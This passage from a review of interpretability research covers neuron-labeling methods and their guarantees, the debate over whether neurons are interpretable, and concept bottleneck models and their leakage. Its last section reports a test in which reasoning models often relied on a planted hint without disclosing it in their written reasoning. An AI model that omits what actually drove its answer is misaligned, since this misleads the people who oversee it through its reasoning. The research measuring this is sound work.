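Linear Explanations ranked first even though it could use only one concept, so weighted sums can't explain the result. The team attributes it to the method's attempt to fit the whole range of activations, while the others concentrate on the highest. The language-model methods often gave descriptions that were too specific, and their quality varied more from neuron to neuron. These methods used Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, both from 2024, so newer models might do better.

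Three of the five methods come from the lab, and the top-scoring method learned its labels from SigLIP, which was also used, in part, to judge the results. That method still came first on ratings alone, but its lead over Describe-and-Dissect on ResNet-50 was then only about 0.02, with a standard error of just over 0.01 on each score. All the scores are low. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation, although rating errors probably lower the figure.

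### Guarantees for neuron labels

A label also depends on which images are in the probing dataset. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) works out how much this matters by treating neuron labeling as machine learning in reverse. In labeling, the computer searches for a concept that matches a fixed neuron, whereas in training it searches for a network that matches a fixed concept. Standard results on how well a model's measured performance carries over to new data therefore apply to labels too.

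Suppose the measure of agreement is accuracy, the share of images on which the neuron and the concept are both present or both absent. With n random images and |C| candidate concepts, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every measured accuracy is within

r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

of its true value. The best-looking concept is then at most 2r worse than the best one. For 20,000 words, 50,000 images and 95% confidence, r is about 0.012, so the chosen word is within about 2.3 percentage points of the best.

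Some metrics give weaker guarantees for rare concepts. AUROC is the chance that an image with the concept activates the neuron more than an image without it, so random guessing scores 0.5. For a concept in one image per thousand, the margin r for AUROC is 0.37, which makes the guarantee nearly useless. Accuracy has the tightest margin but failed both label tests. IoU passed both tests and is a reasonable compromise, with a margin of at most about 0.05 if the neuron is active on 5% of the images.

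The guarantee takes the concept scores as given, so it doesn't cover CLIP's own mistakes. It also assumes that the probing images are a random sample, so it doesn't apply if someone alters them. Srivastava's 2023 paper on corrupting neuron explanations had already showed that small changes to the probing images can alter many labels.

Yan and colleagues measure how stable a neuron's label is by drawing 100 new datasets from the probing images, with repeats allowed, and labeling the neuron on each one. They report the smallest set of most frequent labels that together account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. On ResNet-50, Network Dissection's labels were concrete and fairly stable, possibly because the method uses the position of the activation. CLIP-Dissect's labels varied more and included abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic".

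The team also proves a lower limit on the chance that this group contains the right concept. The proof assumes that one candidate is right and beats all others by a fixed margin, which is doubtful for a neuron that responds to several things. It also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they use the same images and can share errors.

### Are neurons the right thing to explain?

Many researchers gave up on interpreting single neurons because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs several unrelated concepts into each neuron. If this is right, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can interpret the network, usually with a sparse autoencoder. The lab's evaluation methods work either way, since they apply to anything that produces one number per input, including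 a sparse autoencoder's features. But CLIP-Dissect is much more useful if most neurons have one main meaning.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual neurons do have clear meanings. He had helped establish the older view that many neurons respond to unrelated things, which drew on a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and car fronts. He now thinks the network's late layers were confusing because of design flaws and weak tools. In a version with standard architectural improvements but the same size and training data, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

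Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. He attributes most of the remaining confusion to neurons starting to respond to related things during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls the audits preliminary and says the percentage depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

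Critics think he claims too much. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. Hilton could be right even if individual neurons are readable, because a researcher could know what every neuron responds to and still not know how they work together.

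Goodfire followed with measurements on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one function or one that clearly dominated, though the team accepts that some mix unrelated things. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. That test may be too easy on broad descriptions, since "animals" would pass for a neuron that responds only to dogs, by separating passages about dogs from most random text.

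If weak activations matter so little, an explanation that covers only the strong ones may be good enough for some purposes, which would weaken the case for scoring explanations over the whole range of activations. But this result comes from one language model, and the lab's comparisons use image classifiers. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a study of 23 open models, found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word) but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 20 times as many as the smallest, so there are more neurons to interpret even if each one is clear.

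Other evidence favors neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship program at Anthropic, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases.

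One of their examples shows that the lab's explanations can miss how a neuron affects the output. A neuron in a Llama model pushes the output toward "John" in two unrelated cases, when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the Gospel writer. The neuron's automatically generated description covers only the inputs that activate it and doesn't mention "John". CLIP-Dissect and Linear Explanations also describe only inputs, a limit that Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge.

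Knowing both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output is already useful in safety work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used both to choose neurons for detecting harmful text. These neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples, so they are most useful where nobody has collected such examples.

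## Building models that reason through named concepts

Labeling neurons after training can only describe what a network happened to learn. With a concept bottleneck model (CBM), the designers choose the concepts first and then train the network to use them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave the design its name in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. In symbols, the prediction is

ŷ = f(g(x))

where g scores the concepts in an input x and f predicts from the scores, so a user can change a score and see how the prediction changes.

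Koh and colleagues tried this on knee x-rays, using 10 concepts that radiologists assess when grading arthritis, such as bone spurs. They also tried it on CUB, a set of 11,788 photos of 200 bird species. Their best bird model identified the species correctly 80.1% of the time, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary network. On the x-rays, the CBMs did about as well as the ordinary network or slightly better. Replacing two of the x-ray model's concept scores with radiologists' readings cut its typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

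The drawback is the labeling, which for CUB required people to judge every photo on 312 attributes, about 3.7 million judgments in all. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) explains that only one person labeled each photo, so the labels are noisy. Most researchers use a cleaned version with 112 attributes, in which every bird of a species gets the same labels by majority vote. A crow photographed from behind can therefore be labeled with a breast color that isn't visible in the photo.

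### Label-Free CBM

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) removed the hand labeling in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their method converts an existing network, called the backbone, in four steps:

1. The language model GPT-3 lists important features of each class, things often seen around it, and broader categories it belongs to. Filters remove phrases over 30 characters, near-duplicates, phrases too close to a class name, and concepts that CLIP hardly detects in the training images.
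2. The program runs every training image through the backbone and through CLIP, and stores the backbone's features and CLIP's score for each concept.
3. A new layer learns to turn the backbone's features into one score per concept that rises and falls with CLIP's. The program drops any concept for which the match is poor.
4. A final layer predicts the class from a weighted sum of concept scores. A penalty during training pushes most weights to zero, leaving about 25 to 35 per class.

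The class-name filter prevents empty explanations, such as calling something a cat because it scores high on "cat".

For step 3, the team needed a measure of agreement that training could improve by small adjustments, which ruled out CLIP-Dissect's usual formula. They took the new layer's scores q and CLIP's scores p for one concept across all images, rescaled each to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and computed

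sim = Σ qᵢ³pᵢ³ / (‖q³‖ ‖p³‖)

Cubing turns scores of 1 and 3 into 1 and 27, so the images that show the concept most strongly count most.

The ImageNet model used 4,505 concepts and classified 71.95% of images correctly, compared with 76.13% for the ordinary network. An ordinary network with an equally sparse final layer reached 74.35%, so a little under half of the drop in accuracy comes from sparsity and the rest from the concepts.

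In one case the model mistook a strainer for a poke bonnet, a kind of hat. Its score for "a hat" was 2.70, and setting that score to zero changed the answer to "strainer". Oikarinen and colleagues also made five permanent edits, changing 10 of the final layer's 4.5 million weights. The edits corrected 38 predictions on the validation images and made 17 correct ones wrong. For fields such as medicine, where CLIP is weaker, the researchers still recommend using human labels when available.

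### Information leakage

A model can predict accurately even if its concept scores don't mean what their names suggest. Koh and colleagues had already seen a sign of this in an x-ray model that they trained mainly to predict the grade and only lightly to match the concepts. When they replaced its concept scores with the true values, its predictions got slightly worse, so the final stage was relying on something other than the named concepts.

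A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the backbone describes each image with two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and the concept layer computes

"striped" = z₁ + z₂
"red" = z₁ − z₂

Neither score is related to stripes or redness. But half their sum is z₁ and half their difference is z₂, so the final layer can recover all the information from the backbone and predict just as well as before.

In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) prove a general version. Take a backbone with d features and a layer of k "concepts" with random weights. When k is less than d, the average squared error in reproducing an ordinary linear classifier with weights w is at most

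λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖²

where λ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. When k reaches d, the error is zero. The backbone of the ImageNet model above has 2,048 features, fewer than half its 4,505 concepts, so a random layer of that size could lose nothing. The proof assumes that the final layer may use every concept, which suggests limiting how many it uses.

### VLG-CBM and the number of effective concepts

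VLG-CBM also starts with a language model's list of concepts for each class, but takes its labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text prompts. The detector searches each training photo for the concepts proposed for its class and draws a box around each one it finds. The program ignores low-confidence boxes and drops any concept that has no other boxes. This helps remove concepts no picture can show, such as "loud music", which had ended up in a Label-Free CBM. The concept layer then learns to predict which concepts have boxes. Some of its training images are crops of a single box, labeled only with that box's concept.

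To compare models fairly, Srivastava and colleagues introduced the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight per class:

NEC = (1/C) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[Wᵢⱼ ≠ 0]

C is the number of classes, Wᵢⱼ is the weight of concept j for class i, and the bracket counts 1 for each nonzero weight. If one class uses four concepts and another uses six, the NEC is 5. They chose 5 as the main setting because a person can easily check that many. The table gives accuracy at that setting:

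| Dataset and backbone | Random concepts | Label-Free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

On the fifth dataset, Places365, VLG-CBM led Label-Free CBM by 4.27 percentage points, its smallest lead. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, VLG-CBM did better using five concepts per class than Label-Free CBM did using about 30.

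Showing users only the top few of the many concepts a model uses can mislead them. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per class on CUB, 49% of Label-Free CBM's predictions changed. VLG-CBM already had about five weights per class, and 0.12% of its predictions changed.

The last row of the table is a problem for NEC, though. Random concepts scored 68.9% there, well ahead of Label-Free CBM and only 7 points behind VLG-CBM. The ResNet-18 backbone in that row had already learned to recognize these birds, so the final layer could probably find a few scores among the 512 random ones that happened to suit each species. A low NEC seems to limit leakage much less when the backbone has already learned the classes.

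VLG-CBM's labels can also carry class information, because the detector checks each photo only for the concepts proposed for its class. If the language model lists "red beak" for cardinals but not for Caspian terns, which also have red beaks, every tern photo counts as lacking one. The "red beak" score may then come to mean something closer to "cardinal", which NEC can't detect.

### Outside tests

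In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) tested both of the lab's methods on computer-generated pictures of objects with a known shape, color and texture, such as a red striped square, so they knew the correct value of every concept. They then replaced each model's final layer with the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes. If the concept scores had been right, accuracy would have stayed high. It fell from 99% to 54% for Label-Free CBM with CLIP, and from 100% to 4% for VLG-CBM. Guessing would give about 3%.

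VLG-CBM still got 85% of individual concept values right, but accuracy is as weak a measure here as it was for neuron labels, since most concepts are absent from any one picture.

The type of labeling error matters more than the number of errors. When Schmalwasser and colleagues trained Label-Free CBM on correct labels with 25% random noise added, it got 98% of concept values right, because random errors tend to cancel out. Systematic errors don't, so if a detector reports a boat wherever there is water, the concept layer learns to score water as "boat".

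These results apply to the lab's methods, though Grounding DINO's errors were on average slightly less systematic than CLIP's. The researchers attribute its failures to the test images, which were plain shapes on a white background, unlike the photos it learned from. The test therefore doesn't show how often VLG-CBM's concepts are wrong on ordinary photos. It is a stronger warning for medical scans, which also look little like everyday photos.

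Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked whether CBMs help people make decisions. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, 705 participants either judged whether emails were fraudulent or identified which of two sparrow species a photo showed. The model was right on eight of the ten items each person saw.

| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
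|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Overall, people who saw the model's concepts did not do significantly better than those who saw only its answer. But on emails that the model got wrong, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them raised their group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly above the answer-only group, though people who bother to edit may simply be more motivated. Excluding them made no difference for emails, where the concepts were more subjective.

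Bogani and colleagues built their own models, with six concepts and human labels, so their results apply only indirectly to the lab's methods. VLG-CBM gives people a similar number of concepts to check, five per class, but its machine-made labels may be less reliable. If so, the benefits could be smaller, because Bogani's team found signs that wrong concepts reduce people's trust.

### From images to language

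CB-LLM, which Chung-En Sun, Oikarinen, Berk Ustun and Weng presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, applies the bottleneck to language models. For classifying text, it replaces CLIP with a model that compares sentences by meaning and scores how well each concept fits a passage. The method then sets the scores of concepts from other classes to zero, which improves the concept labels but, as in VLG-CBM, ties them to the class. The resulting classifiers are about as accurate as ordinary ones. Writing text is harder, because no list of concepts contains everything needed to choose the next word. CB-LLM therefore adds unnamed neurons beside the named ones and trains them not to encode the named concepts. A user can steer what the model writes by increasing the activation of a named neuron, such as one for negative sentiment. But the unnamed neurons also affect every word, so this version is a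 much looser bottleneck.

### Choosing concepts or discovering them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns features that nobody chose in advance. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) combined SAEs with concept bottleneck models. They first trained an ordinary SAE with 65,536 features on CLIP's image network and gave each feature two scores. The interpretability score measured how well the feature matched its best label from CLIP-Dissect. To measure steerability, they turned the feature up while LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, processed a blank white picture. They then asked LLaVA to describe the picture in one word and compared that word with the label.

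Only 19% of the features were above average on both scores. If the two properties were unrelated, about 17% would be, so a clear label is a poor predictor of whether a feature can control the output. The SAE also lacked 27% of the concepts on one ImageNet list and 45% on another, even though it was trained on ImageNet images.

Their CB-SAE keeps the best 30,000 features and adds a layer for the user's concepts that these features lack. The new layer learns to match CLIP's concept scores and to help rebuild the original activations. It also learns to make each concept readable from the rebuilt activations, so that changing a score has an effect. Across three systems, interpretability rose by an average of 32.1% and steerability by 14.5%. The steerability gain ranged from 2.1% for the image generator UnCLIP to 27.5% for one version of LLaVA.

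Most of the improvement comes from removing weak features. On that version of LLaVA, average interpretability was 0.154 for the original SAE, 0.238 for the features kept after pruning, and 0.244 once the new concepts were included. The kept features were slightly more steerable without the new concepts. The team had pruned features by interpretability and steerability, so higher averages were expected. The added layer mainly helps by supplying missing concepts. Its interpretability is high, at 0.323, but CLIP provided its training labels and a larger version of CLIP helped grade it.

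Fixing the list of concepts in advance guarantees a score for every concept the user asks for, but the score may be wrong. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) favors this approach because experts can supply the concepts that matter for their task. Its weakness is that the list may leave out relevant concepts. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Caption Bottleneck Models* that lists a language model writes from class names can miss cues specific to a dataset. For example, an x-ray classifier might be relying on a hospital's printed marker, which a list of symptoms would never reveal.

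A discovered feature might reveal the marker, but discovery can miss a concept that the user needs. In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) present a method that picks the SAE features that best reproduce an ordinary classifier's predictions and names them afterward. It needed fewer concepts than Label-Free CBM and three other methods on five of six image datasets. However, it can't find a concept that the SAE lacks, and it copies any misleading shortcut that the classifier relies on.

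CBMs also leave much of the network unexplained. In Label-Free CBM, the final layer is readable, but the backbone that produces the concept scores is still mostly a black box. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain those earlier steps too, so the two approaches can complement each other.

### Editing and training reasoning models

The lab has recently studied reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before answering. These models sometimes stop reasoning too early and get even simple math problems wrong, which ThinkEdit (2025), by Sun, Yan and Weng, tries to correct. The team found a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to short reasoning, identified the few attention heads (components that move information between words) that contribute most to it, and edited those heads' weights to weaken the effect. Changing about 0.1% of the model's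 parameters raised accuracy on its shortest responses by more than five percentage points.

Steer2Edit (2026) extends this idea to other behaviors. Researchers often steer a model by adding the same direction to its activations every time it runs, which can damage unrelated abilities. Steer2Edit instead uses the direction to identify which attention heads and neurons to edit permanently. In one application, it shortened reasoning by about 12% on average with similar accuracy.

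ReFIne is closer in spirit to a bottleneck, because it trains models to organize their reasoning into named parts. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReFIne*, had models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters restate the problem, list the facts, make a plan, reason, answer, and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The models first learned from about 8,000 examples and then practiced on 2,000 problems. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer, the right structure, references to the earlier parts, and well-judged confidence. With confidence p as a fraction and y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the last part was

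1 − (p − y)²

A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.19, and one given with 30% confidence earns 0.91.

To test faithfulness, Sun and colleagues added a hint to problems that a professor had indicated the correct answer, then looked at the problems a model got right only with the hint. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter ReFIne model mentioned the hint in 93% of these cases, compared with 63% for a similar model trained without the structure. The gap was much smaller in some other tests. On graduate-level science questions, for example, it was 86% against 82% for the largest model.

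The format probably explains part of the gain, since a hint in the question is an obvious thing to include in a list of facts. Influences that don't appear in the question, such as a bias from training, would be harder to disclose, and the hint test doesn't cover them.
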